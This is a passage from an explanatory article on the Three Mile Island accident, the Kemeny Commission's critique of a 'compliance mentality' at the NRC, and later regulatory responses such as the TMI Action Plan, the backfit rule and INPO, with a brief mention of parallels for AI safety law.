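# The compliance mentality after Three Mile Island, risk-informed nuclear regulation, and AI safety law

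## The accident at Three Mile Island and how reactors were licensed in 1979

The compliance mentality is the habit of treating compliance with regulations as if it were safety. In 1979, a presidential commission investigating the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania found that the electricity companies and their federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had become preoccupied with regulations. The phrase "compliance mentality" was applied to this finding later. The NRC has since kept most of its detailed rules and added a second system, which ranks equipment and violations by calculated risk and sometimes regulates results instead of methods. Legislators writing safety law for artificial intelligence face a related choice between telling developers what to do and telling them what to achieve.

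### The accident

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor. In this type of reactor, uranium fuel in the core heats water that circulates in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This primary water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make the steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water and steam, keeps the primary pressure steady. After the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with several percent of the reactor's full power, so the core has to stay under water long after shutdown.

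At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what happened next, almost second by second at first. The turbine shut down. With no feedwater to carry heat away, the water cooling the reactor grew hotter and its pressure rose. After three seconds a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let off steam, and five seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The pressure then fell, and at thirteen seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for the next two hours and twenty minutes.

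In the control room, an indicator light for the valve went out. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only that an electrical signal to close had been sent, and no instrument showed directly whether the valve had moved. They might have realized their mistake from the high temperature in the pipe downstream, but there had been a leak into that pipe for weeks and they were used to high readings. Backup feedwater pumps had meanwhile started automatically, but for eight minutes none of their water reached the steam generators because valves in the lines were closed, perhaps since a test two days earlier. The Commission concluded that this delay added to the confusion but otherwise had little effect on the outcome.

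About two minutes in, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that forces water into the primary loop. It delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute, which was the right response to a leak. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had learned in training to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, since without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. Because a valve at the top of the pressurizer was open and steam was forming elsewhere in the loop, the pressurizer could fill while the system as a whole emptied. Within a few minutes the operators had shut down one injection pump and throttled the other, leaving a flow of less than 100 gallons a minute.

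Over the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through the valve, more than a third of the primary system's capacity. The main circulation pumps began to shake as they drew in steam mixed with water, and the operators turned them off. Without that flow, the water in the core boiled down until it no longer covered the top of the fuel. The fuel overheated, its metal cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, and part of the core melted. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a second valve behind the relief valve, which stopped the leak. They did not restore steady forced cooling until that evening.

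When the Commission reported seven months later, it was still unsure how much fuel had melted. Workers who later opened the reactor found that about half the core had melted. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, but says the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, likewise describes a severe crisis without a catastrophic release. The NRC attributes the meltdown to equipment malfunctions, design-related problems and worker errors. The emergency equipment that the regulations required was in place, and it worked until the operators turned it down. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency injection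 running.

### How the NRC judged a plant safe

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to take over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The president appoints the agency's five commissioners, who lead it, and the Senate confirms them. The agency's basic legal duty is to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety, and the statute lets it decide what "adequate" means for a given plant.

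Regulators judged designs largely on paper, by asking how each plant would behave in a fixed set of imagined accidents. They could not judge safety by counting real accidents, because the industry was young and its plants had grown quickly. Walker recounts that by 1962 six fairly small private plants were supplying the grid. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting a loss, to open the market. Orders then surged, and utilities came to favour ever larger units. Three Mile Island's Unit 2, at around 900 megawatts, had been in commercial operation for three months when it melted down.

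The design-basis accident that dominated the analysis was the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the primary system, which would empty the reactor in well under a minute. A licence applicant had to show by calculation, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the emergency cooling system would refill the vessel before the fuel cladding passed a temperature limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The reasoning was that a plant that could survive such a break could also survive smaller ones.

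The NRC also applied the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one of its components fails. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs two, with separate power supplies, so that one still works if the other is lost. The criterion applies regardless of how likely a failure is. A component that breaks once a year is treated the same as one that breaks once in ten thousand years. The analysis does not cover two unrelated failures at once, or an operator switching off a working system. Engineers call this approach deterministic. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactor designs, defines deterministic rules as those that assess safety without considering the probability or frequency of events.

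The design-basis accidents also determined which equipment the regulator cared about most. The law classified equipment as "safety-related" if the analysis relied on it to shut the reactor down, keep the primary system intact or limit a release. This equipment had to meet strict requirements for manufacture, testing and record-keeping. Other equipment received much less scrutiny, including the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island.

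The individual rules were based on an older principle, defense in depth, which the NRC's *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (2012) still lists among the agency's established practices. It calls for several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure or mistaken estimate leads to a release. Metal cladding encloses the fuel, the steel primary system encloses the cladding, and a thick concrete containment building encloses the primary system. At Three Mile Island, the cladding failed and the primary system leaked. The containment building held, although some radioactive gas escaped through piping into a neighbouring building.

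A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. It applied for the permit based on a preliminary design, and a public hearing always preceded the decision. Years later, when the plant was nearly built, the company submitted its final safety analysis and applied for the operating licence. Unit 2 received its construction permit in 1969 and its operating licence in February 1978. From then on, NRC inspectors checked the plant's equipment, procedures and records against the regulations and the licence conditions, and cited the company, the licensee, for violations.

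The accident did not fit this scheme well. A large pipe break is over quickly, and automatic systems handle nearly all of the response. At Three Mile Island the opening was small and water escaped for hours, while operators had to interpret confusing instruments and decide what to do. The accident also combined a stuck valve, a misleading light and a mistaken human decision, whereas the formal analysis assumed one failed component.

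### Four ways to write a rule

Most of the requirements just described were prescriptive, and the later history is mainly about the alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The backup feedwater pump, which ran for eight minutes at Three Mile Island without delivering water to the steam generators, illustrates the differences between these approaches.

A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or method a plant must use. For example, it might require two backup pumps, built to a named engineering standard and wired to separate power supplies, and require the staff to run each pump every month by a set procedure. An inspector can check each requirement against a checklist.

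A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company. It might require that 500 gallons a minute reach the steam generators within one minute of a demand, and that the system be ready 98 percent of the time (the figures are invented). The company could meet it with two pumps, with three cheaper ones, or with better maintenance. Where the regulator measures the flow matters a great deal. On 28 March 1979, a plant could have passed a rule that measured flow at the pump outlet even though no water was reaching the steam generators. The NRC defined the performance-based approach in a white paper that the commissioners approved in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1999). The approach needs something measurable or calculable to monitor, objective criteria for judging it, and freedom for the licensee in how to meet them. Missing the target must also not in itself create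 an immediate danger. A regulator can therefore write such a rule for the readiness of a pump but hardly for the melting of a core, since the harm would have occurred by the time the failure was detected. Some reactor rules already had performance-based features by then. In a 1998 paper to the commissioners, NRC staff pointed to containment testing, operators' licences and the Maintenance Rule, which governs how plants keep their equipment reliable.

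Under a management-based rule, the company must write its own plan. It would have to work out how the plant could lose feedwater, decide what to test and how to check that someone has reopened the valves afterwards, train the staff, record what they do, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. The inspector checks whether the plan is sound and whether people follow it.

Risk-informed regulation matches the attention given to the pump to its importance for safety. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of what can go wrong, how often and with what consequences, to estimate how much more often the core would be damaged if the pump were unavailable. If the increase is large, the regulator demands more frequent tests or a spare. If another source of water could easily take over, the regulator may relax the requirements after checking that the change preserves safety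 margins and defense in depth. The white paper distinguishes this from a "risk-based" approach, which relies on the calculated number alone and which the commissioners did not endorse. The other kinds of rule can each be risk-informed or not. According to a later NRC notice in the Federal Register, activities that cannot be made risk-informed could still become more performance-based.

The distinction between the first three kinds comes largely from Coglianese and Lazer (2003). *Management-Based Regulation* divides an organization's work into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls technology-based, apply to the acting, performance-based rules to the output, and management-based rules to the planning. In their analysis, the best kind depends on what the regulator can easily find out. Performance-based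 rules suit cases where it can measure the output, or a stand-in that tracks the output closely. If the companies are much alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and prescribe it. Where neither condition holds, a duty to plan has the best case, because the companies know far more about their own hazards than the government does. The paper's examples include the hazard-control plans that the US Department of Agriculture has required of meat processors since 1996, and the process safety rule for chemical plants that followed the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. American reactors in 1979 met neither condition well. Severe accidents were too rare to serve as a measure, and the plants, which came from four manufacturers and a larger number of engineering firms, differed a good deal from one another.

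One weakness of a planning duty is that a company may write a plan and shelve it. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only after it has planned, and E(M) is the value it expects beforehand.

- If E(M) − C and M are both positive, the company plans and acts without any law.
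- If E(M) − C is negative but M is positive, the company would not plan unprompted, but once it has a plan it will carry it out. The regulator need only require the planning.
- If E(M) − C is positive but M is negative, the company plans voluntarily and then balks at the cost, so the regulator must enforce the carrying out.
- If both are negative, the regulator has to enforce both stages. They think this is probably the most common case.

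A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the second pattern. It requires companies to write reduction plans but not to follow them, and in one survey about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the facilities were describing their own conduct and "some" may mean only the projects that paid for themselves. Under the third pattern, companies have a reason to stop planning, or to hide what they learn, if the government enforces only the plans they volunteer. Protection against a rare accident seems likely to fall under the fourth pattern much of the time, because in an ordinary year a company sees only what the precaution costs.

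*Rule Design*, a later work by Coglianese, arranges rules in a two-by-two grid by whether they address means or ends and whether they do so narrowly or broadly. Prescriptive rules are narrow rules about means, performance-based rules are narrow rules about ends, and management-based rules are broad rules about means. The fourth type, the general duty, is a broad rule about ends that requires only avoiding the ultimate harm. For the backup pump, the general duty would be "keep the core cooled."

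### The Kemeny Commission

President Jimmy Carter set up the inquiry within two weeks of the accident. It is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The 12 members included the governor of Arizona, a professor of nuclear engineering, the head of the steelworkers' union and a woman who lived near the plant. Over six months they held public hearings, and their staff took more than 150 depositions. They delivered their report to Carter on 30 October 1979.

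The members studied one accident at one plant, together with the company that ran it, the firms that supplied it and the agency that had licensed it, the NRC. Their report does not decide whether the United States should go on building reactors, which they thought would require a much wider study of economics, politics and the environment. Nor did they examine radioactive waste disposal, uranium mining and the rest of the fuel cycle, the spread of nuclear weapons or the military uses of nuclear energy. Their conclusions about the industry therefore rest on a close study of one case, supplemented by what they learned about the NRC, whose rules applied to every plant in the country.

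## How meeting the rules came to be treated as safety

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the fundamental problems were with people and organizations, not equipment. It wrote that to prevent another accident as serious, the NRC would have to change its organization, its practices and, above all, its attitudes. The nuclear industry would have to do the same, to the extent that the companies the Commission had studied were typical. President Carter had asked for recommendations that would prevent any future nuclear accident, but the Commission did not claim that its recommendations would be enough to assure safety.

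### The Commission's diagnosis

The idea behind the phrase "compliance mentality" comes from one paragraph in the overview of the Commission's report, under the heading "Attitudes and Practices". The members accepted that the NRC had to issue regulations, but they were convinced that regulations alone could not make a plant safe. They thought regulations as long and complex as those of 1979 could even work against safety, because the utility, its suppliers and the NRC all had to spend immense effort ensuring compliance. "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety," they wrote. They thought only an absorbing concern with safety itself would make plants safe.

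The paragraph makes two claims. The first is that engineers who spend their days on compliance have less time to look for hazards that no rule mentions. The second is that people who have met every requirement may conclude that the plant is safe and stop checking. A company could fix the shortage of time by hiring more engineers, but that would not correct the mistaken belief.

The Commission called the preoccupation with equipment the most serious "mindset" it found, ahead of this one, because it had led everyone to play down the people who ran the plants. Witnesses kept using the word. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used it five times in ten minutes at one hearing. He thought the agency had seen the operator as "a force for good", so leaving him out of a safety analysis seemed cautious. Analysts who leave operators out don't count on them to rescue the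 plant, but they also don't examine what happens if operators switch off the pumps.

The two attitudes reinforced each other. The regulations reflected the engineers' view of what could go wrong, so a company that followed them closely gave little thought to slow leaks and confused operators. The Commission pointed out that combinations of minor failures were likely to happen much more often than the huge accidents. It also blamed the industry's good record. After many years with no evidence that a reactor had hurt any member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction. The Commission wanted everyone to assume instead that nuclear power is dangerous by nature, and to keep questioning whether the safeguards were sufficient.

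### The relief valve and the block valve

The Commission's best-known example of the problem concerns two valves on the same pipe, the relief valve and the block valve behind it. The operators finally stopped the leak by closing the block valve. According to finding G.8 of the Commission's report, neither valve was classified as safety-related, in each case because the other valve was there. Either exemption is reasonable if the other valve is dependable, but together they meant that neither of the valves that could stop a leak through this pipe had to meet the stricter standard.

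Equipment not labeled "safety-related" did not have to go through the NRC's licensing review or have a backup, and inspectors usually did not look at it. The NRC had no precise criteria for assigning the label. The utility first decided which equipment should have it, and the agency approved the decision. Since the label added costs, the utility had a reason to apply it to few items.

The Commission concluded that these artificial categories had caused the NRC to miss important safety problems and led the industry to merely comply with regulations and equate compliance with safe operation. It objected to the strict two-way division and wanted the NRC to rank components by how much they mattered to the safety of the whole plant.

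Thomas Pigford, the professor of nuclear engineering among the members, disputed this finding in a supplemental view printed with the report. He pointed out that unlabelled equipment still had to meet requirements suited to its ordinary function, and that the NRC sometimes reviewed whether to reclassify it. An applicant analysing an accident also could not assume that an unlabelled active component, such as a pump or a powered valve, would work. Pigford rightly presented this rule as strict, but it has the same gap as the reasoning about operators that Mattson described. It required applicants to assume that the component would not help, but not to consider whether it could do harm, as the relief valve did by draining the reactor.

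Pigford thought the engineers had failed to recognize that equipment outside the safety system could call on that system too often, and that operators could defeat it. If he was right, the test for sorting equipment into two categories was a bigger problem than having the categories. Engineers asked whether the plant needed a component to get through a design-basis accident, but they also needed to ask whether the component could start one.

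Pigford also corrected the Commission's description of the single-failure criterion. The members had written that applicants did not have to analyse two independent failures. He replied that an applicant had to assume the failure that starts the accident, the loss of either all external or all internal power, and then the failure of whichever active component would make the accident worst. The criterion therefore required applicants to assume at least three failures rather than one, but it covered only equipment failures, not operators' decisions.

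### Audits and examinations

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, did well on two formal tests of its safety. One was quality assurance, the checks a company uses to confirm that its equipment and work meet their specifications. The Commission found that the company's quality assurance plan met the NRC's requirements, but that the requirements were inadequate. They applied only to safety-related systems, so the plan did not have to cover the relief valve or the condensate polisher, a water-purifying system where the feedwater trouble had probably begun. The NRC also required less review by people outside the line of management than was normal in other industries where failures can kill.

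The other test was the operators' licensing examination. The training programme met the NRC standard, and candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average, but they were still unprepared for the accident. *Energy*, a Time magazine article on the findings, reported that the Commission called the NRC's standards "shallow". A candidate could fail the parts of the examination on emergency procedures and equipment and still pass on the overall average. The NRC set no qualifications for instructors and did not regularly review the training programmes in depth. Operators practised on a simulator owned by the reactor's supplier, Babcock and Wilcox, which could not show the pressurizer filling while the pressure fell, the combination that misled them in March.

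The training result is some of the strongest evidence for the Commission's diagnosis. The operators had scored better than most, so the fault had to lie largely in what the NRC's standard measured. If they had barely passed, the natural conclusion would have been that the NRC should enforce the standard more strictly.

### Inspections and electricity prices

NRC inspectors did little to correct this impression. The Commission found that they relied heavily on the utilities' own records and often checked the paperwork without examining the equipment. For instance, an inspector who read a signed test record for the backup feedwater pumps could have confirmed that someone ran them on schedule without learning that the valves downstream were closed. The Commission also found that the inspection manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand precisely what they were supposed to do.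 When utilities reported incidents, the NRC concentrated on equipment malfunctions and paid little attention to serious operator errors. The agency had no systematic way of searching the reports for patterns.

Pigford doubted that inspectors could do much more. He thought it clearly impractical for them to independently test a substantial amount of construction work, because of the resources required, and considered careful auditing of the industry's own tests the only workable approach. He noted that the NRC had already had full-time inspectors at some plants for over a year, and that unannounced inspections were commonplace at some. With 72 reactors operating and another 92 holding construction permits, he was surely right that the agency could not repeat the companies' work. Because this leaves the regulator dependent on company records, it is more important that inspectors choose some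 items to check in person. The Commission eventually recommended something close to this, asking for better auditing and major unannounced inspections of particular plants.

Companies also had a financial reason not to go beyond the rules. State agencies set the prices that utilities could charge and decided which costs they could pass on to customers. A utility could easily justify the expense of equipment the NRC had ordered, but it might have to bear the cost of equipment it installed voluntarily. Companies also feared that if they proposed an improvement or reported a problem, the NRC would turn it into a new requirement. The Commission concluded only that the regulations and the way states set prices "may in some instances" have deterred companies from proposing safety measures. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning duties predicts the same reluctance.

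### The warnings from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, nearly the same events occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators turned off the emergency injection. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so the core was producing much less heat than the one at Three Mile Island. After about twenty minutes, the operators realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The core was not damaged.

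Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox understood how much worse it could have been. One of them, Joseph Kelly, suggested in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer guidance on when to stop the injection. According to the Commission, a senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned in February 1978 that under other circumstances the same mistake could cause a very serious accident, and urged the company in the strongest terms to issue clear instructions. Colleagues in another department then asked whether his instructions might lead operators to fill the whole system with water, which could damage it. The company had not settled the question thirteen months later, when the operators at Three Mile Island made the mistake Dunn had described.

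Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before the accident. The company did not tell its other customers about these failures, and its training programme did not emphasize that a relief valve stuck open amounts to a small leak from the reactor. Others had seen parts of the danger. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that the pressurizer level could mislead operators after a small break. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had raised concerns about Davis-Besse within the agency for months, and two of its five commissioners finally heard him out six days before the accident.

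The Commission described this pattern as a lack of "closure". People raised and partly studied important safety issues, but nobody carried them through to a decision, and the lessons did not reach the operators who needed them. This is weaker evidence of a compliance mentality than the labels or the examinations, because companies that face no detailed regulation also lose memoranda, and Dunn's seems to have stalled over an ordinary technical disagreement.

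The General Accounting Office (1980), Congress's audit agency, provides a stronger link in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a review of eight investigations of the accident. It reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, but had not considered most of them important in view of its strategy for licensing and reactor design. The NRC had chosen a set of accidents to worry about, and a small leak that automatic equipment could handle did not rank high among them. A warning about how operators might behave during such a leak therefore had no obvious place in the NRC's process.

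### The rules the plant broke

The obvious objection is that Three Mile Island was not following the rules. A plant procedure told operators to close the block valve if the pipe behind the relief valve grew hotter than 130 degrees Fahrenheit. Before the accident the pipe had been at roughly 180 to 200 degrees, and the operators had left the block valve open. The valves in both backup feedwater lines were closed, though the plant's licence did not allow it to run that way. Metropolitan Edison had also failed to carry out parts of its approved quality assurance plan, including independent reviews of plant operations. Time reported that in the week of the Commission's report the NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000 for safety violations, the most the law allowed.

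In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others over how it had tested for leaks in the reactor's cooling system and reported the results before the accident. The plea shows that the company's failings went beyond following the rules too literally, though BTW Media, an online outlet, rightly cautions against treating it as a legal verdict on the accident.

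NRC inspectors finished an investigation of the accident in August 1979. They concluded that the plant's design, equipment and emergency procedures were adequate to have prevented the serious consequences if people had let the equipment work and followed the procedures, which implied that the remedy was better compliance.

The Commission accepted that the operators' error had been decisive, but said this did not explain why trained people had turned down the emergency cooling. They had received too little training in serious accidents. The relevant procedures were very confusing, and operators could read them in a way that led to the wrong actions. Nobody had passed on the lessons of Davis-Besse. Pigford, who disagreed with his colleagues on much else, agreed that some of the procedures were unworkable. He added that they gave no step-by-step way to identify the problem from the information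 in the control room, although operators were expected to follow written procedures closely.

This reply is convincing for the decision to throttle the injection, but less so for the hot pipe. The instruction to close the block valve at 130 degrees was short and clear. If the operators had followed it in the weeks before the accident, the relief valve could have stuck open on 28 March without draining the reactor, and there would probably have been no meltdown.

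A defender of the diagnosis can answer that the system of labels caused the violation. The relief valve was not labelled safety-related, so inspectors ordinarily ignored it, and a company that equates safety with satisfying inspectors will neglect equipment they ignore. That is plausible, but it makes the diagnosis difficult to disprove, because both following the rules and breaking them count as evidence for it. The explanation also doesn't fit the feedwater valves, which the licence covered directly, although that violation mattered little to the outcome.

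The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the phrase "compliance mentality" suggests. Metropolitan Edison met the NRC's standards for training and for the design of its quality assurance programme, but those standards were too weak. It also broke other requirements, at least one of which would probably have prevented the accident if the company had followed it.

### Disagreement over the cause

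Pigford objected more broadly that the Commission had based its main conclusion on "attitudes", which it had not examined directly and could not have. In his view, it could draw valid conclusions only from what people had done, such as which problems they had addressed and which regulations they had issued. Even if it could measure attitudes, he did not see how a rule or a reorganization would change them. He preferred to say that the system had no effective way to learn from experience at operating plants, adopt up-to-date technology or develop enough competent people. He also thought his colleagues had generalized too far because, as far as he knew, the inquiry had taken evidence from only one company in the rest of the industry, and only on a single narrow issue.

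Yet Pigford agreed that the industry behaved as the Commission described. He wrote that the NRC's practices "encourage the industry merely to comply with NRC rules". He blamed the agency's reluctance to credit companies for safety innovations and its insistence on many rules he considered technically unreasonable. His list of the NRC's main problems began with its lack of quantified safety goals, which left it with no standard for judging whether a precaution was adequate. He also said the agency could not set priorities in proportion to the risk to the public. Too few of its staff had designed or run the equipment they regulated, and too few could assess a plant as a whole.

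Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, thought the Commission had left unresolved the most serious question of the inquiry, which was who should be allowed to run a nuclear plant. The Commission had found that Metropolitan Edison lacked the knowledge, expertise and personnel to operate or maintain the plant adequately, and Babbitt saw many signs that other utilities had the same problem. About 40 utilities were running reactors, and until then the NRC had assumed that any utility that wanted one could have one. Because utilities were monopolies, the badly managed ones survived. Babbitt cited a proposal by the physicist Alvin Weinberg to hand nuclear generation to a few organizations that would do nothing else. If Babbitt was right, the form of the rules matters less than the Commission implied, because a company without competent engineers will do badly under any rules.

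Russell Peterson, president of the National Audubon Society, an environmental group, used the Commission's own language to criticize it. He wrote that neither its members nor their staff were free of the mindset that nuclear energy is adequately safe. He regretted that no technically qualified critic of nuclear safety had given the study a penetrating critique.

A separate inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from an outside group led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached a similar view of the regulator in January 1980. The Rogovin report found that the main deficiencies in reactor safety lay in management, with hardware playing a smaller part, and it judged the NRC itself to be hardly managed at all. It found that the agency had concentrated on reviewing designs and had almost ignored operator training, the design of control rooms for human use, and the competence of the utilities'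 managers.

The two inquiries emphasized different problems. The Kemeny Commission stressed that the rules were so voluminous that they absorbed everyone's attention. Rogovin's group was more concerned with what the NRC had left out, and recommended that it make much greater use of quantitative risk analysis to find the accidents that contributed most to the danger. Cutting the number of rules might ease the problem Kemeny's group described, but it would not fill the gaps Rogovin's group found.

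### What the Commission recommended

Although the Commission criticized regulations, it recommended a stronger regulator that would prescribe strict standards. A single administrator, answerable to the president, would replace the five commissioners at the head of the NRC. The agency would set higher standards for the organization and management of licensees, including their expertise, finances, quality assurance and maintenance. It would also adopt criteria for revoking licences and for shutting down plants immediately after certain violations.

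Six members wanted to go further and stop all new construction permits until the president and Congress had considered the reports on the accident. Four voted against this and two abstained, so the proposal fell one vote short of the seven it needed.

Several of the Commission's recommendations addressed the faults described above. It recommended that the agency broaden its definition of safety matters beyond the items labelled safety-related and search operating experience systematically for patterns. The agency's reviewers were to examine how a plant's major systems interact and pay more attention to multiple failures. The Commission also asked state agencies to consider the effect on safety when deciding which costs utilities could recover from customers.

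The Commission told the industry that meeting government regulations does not guarantee safety, so companies had to set and police their own standards of excellence in addition to the NRC's. It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry was then setting up, could independently evaluate plants against those standards. It also called for each company to have a separate safety group that reported to senior management.

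The Commission also said the regulator should have to explain how it traded safety against cost, and should presume in favour of making a safety improvement unless the cost clearly outweighed it. The members did not say how large an improvement had to be or how to measure it. They had decided at the outset not to examine how safe is "safe enough".

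## The first response: more requirements and industry peer review

The NRC responded to the accident with a long list of new requirements. Many followed the Kemeny Commission's recommendations, but the Commission had not expected improvements to achieve much if the same organizations carried them out in a "business as usual" atmosphere. Meanwhile, the utilities founded an organization to inspect one another's plants against standards higher than the law required.

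### The TMI Action Plan

In May 1980 NRC staff gathered the investigations' recommendations into one programme, the TMI Action Plan. One volume of NRC's *Action Plan* (1980) tabulates the recommendations beside the parts of the plan that dealt with them. That November Darrell Eisenhut, director of the agency's Division of Licensing, wrote to the utilities about the items the commissioners had approved so far. His letter, published as NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), gave the deadlines, the plants each item applied to and how the NRC would review the work. Engineers usually cite the plan and the letter by their report numbers, NUREG-0660 and NUREG-0737.

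The NRC's later *Table III Summary Status All Generic Safety Issues* lists 369 items in the plan, not all of which became requirements. The NRC settled 84 through Eisenhut's letter and 66 through other regulatory documents, and closed most of the rest without issuing such a document.

Many items corrected specific faults at Three Mile Island. Plants had to give operators a reliable sign of whether a relief valve was actually open, and instruments to warn them that the core was losing its cooling. They also had to review their control room layouts and rewrite their emergency procedures. The first tasks in NRC's *Section 1. TMI Action Plan Items* cover operators' experience and training, licensing examinations, simulators, and the new post of shift technical adviser, whose job was to help the crew diagnose an unfamiliar accident.

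The NRC also changed its own work. As Walker recounts, it installed direct telephone lines to every plant, placed more full-time inspectors on site and set up an office to look for patterns in operating data. Such an office might have caught the warning from Davis-Besse. In August 1980 the NRC adopted a rule requiring every new plant to have a satisfactory emergency plan before it could receive an operating licence. State and local governments were to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about 10 miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about 50. The Senate had narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write plans for states that refused to cooperate, so a state could now block a new plant by refusing.

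Few items dealt with attitudes. The closest were a task on how utilities organized and managed their plants, which began with drafting criteria, and another on the NRC's own safety policy. Walker says programmes for evaluating management were unavoidably subjective and caused considerable debate. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has installed a valve indicator but would struggle to prove that its managers have stopped looking for hazards. The plan therefore consisted mostly of the kind of improvement that the Commission considered insufficient. Many of the items were still worth having, since a working indicator on the relief valve, for example, might have let operators end the accident within minutes.

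Carrying out the plan took well over a decade. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985) recommended that the agency report its own and the utilities' progress to Congress. In December 1993 Kenneth Rogers, the NRC's acting chairman, reported that 82 facilities had finished and 61 items remained open, 34 of them at two Browns Ferry reactors in Alabama.

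The work was also expensive. Industry leaders complained of a "big shopping list" of hastily imposed regulations. Utilities had cancelled 28 plants by early 1985, although Walker also blames falling demand for electricity, high interest rates and bad construction. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, an article highly critical of the industry, cites a 1995 econometric study of the period after the accident. The study found that owners had lost more than 90 percent of the profits they could expect from running their existing plants.

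### The backfit rule

A backfit, in the NRC's terms, is a change it orders to the equipment, design, procedures or organization of an already approved plant because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Section 50.109 of the NRC's rules, adopted in 1970, covered backfits but had no cost test. In 1985 the commissioners rewrote it so that the staff had to show that a proposed requirement would substantially increase the protection of the public and that the increase justified the cost.

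Suppose a new pump would halve a plant's chance of a severe accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year, and the plant has 30 years left to run. Suppose also that such an accident would give the surrounding population a combined radiation dose of 2 million person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. (The figures are invented.) The pump would then prevent an expected dose of

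(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 30 × 2,000,000 = 3,000 person-rem.

At the time, the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, so the benefit comes to $3 million. A pump costing $2 million would pass and one costing $10 million would fail. A full analysis would also count property damage and discount benefits far in the future. But the answer depends mostly on the accident probabilities. If both were actually ten times higher, the benefit would be $30 million and the $10 million pump would pass.

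The cost test does not apply to changes needed to ensure adequate protection, to define what adequate protection means, or to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* because it could have let the agency consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC clarified the exceptions and reissued the rule in 1988, and the court upheld it in 1989.

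Commissioners disagreed about how far the agency should restrain itself. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes one who complained in 1985 that no other regulator had been "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities".

The backfit rule limited the growth of regulations that the Kemeny Commission had already found too voluminous, but it did not remove any. It also presumes that a plant that meets the existing regulations provides adequate protection. NRC staff can rebut this presumption, and it is hard to see how the agency could license anything without a default like it. Still, the presumption comes close to equating compliance with safety, which the Kemeny Commission had criticized. A utility that follows the rules can wait for the NRC to prove that a further precaution is worth the money.

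### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee within two weeks of the accident. Later in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with plans for a staff of 200 and an annual budget of $11 million, paid by the utilities. Walker describes two motives. A serious accident at one plant could ruin companies that owned others, so every utility had an interest in how the country's worst-run plant was managed. The executives also wanted to limit the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation into our management".

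Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gave the first in-depth account of how the industry changed. The title refers to the danger that reactor owners shared. Rees calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation", meaning that the members of an industry hold one another to common standards. Federal law also tied reactor owners together financially by requiring all of them to contribute to the damages after a sufficiently costly accident.

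INPO's evaluations are confidential, but the records for one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, show how they worked. Austin, a senior executive at the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, sent the NRC a long letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board (Austin 1988). The letter, marked private and confidential, became public through a freedom-of-information request.

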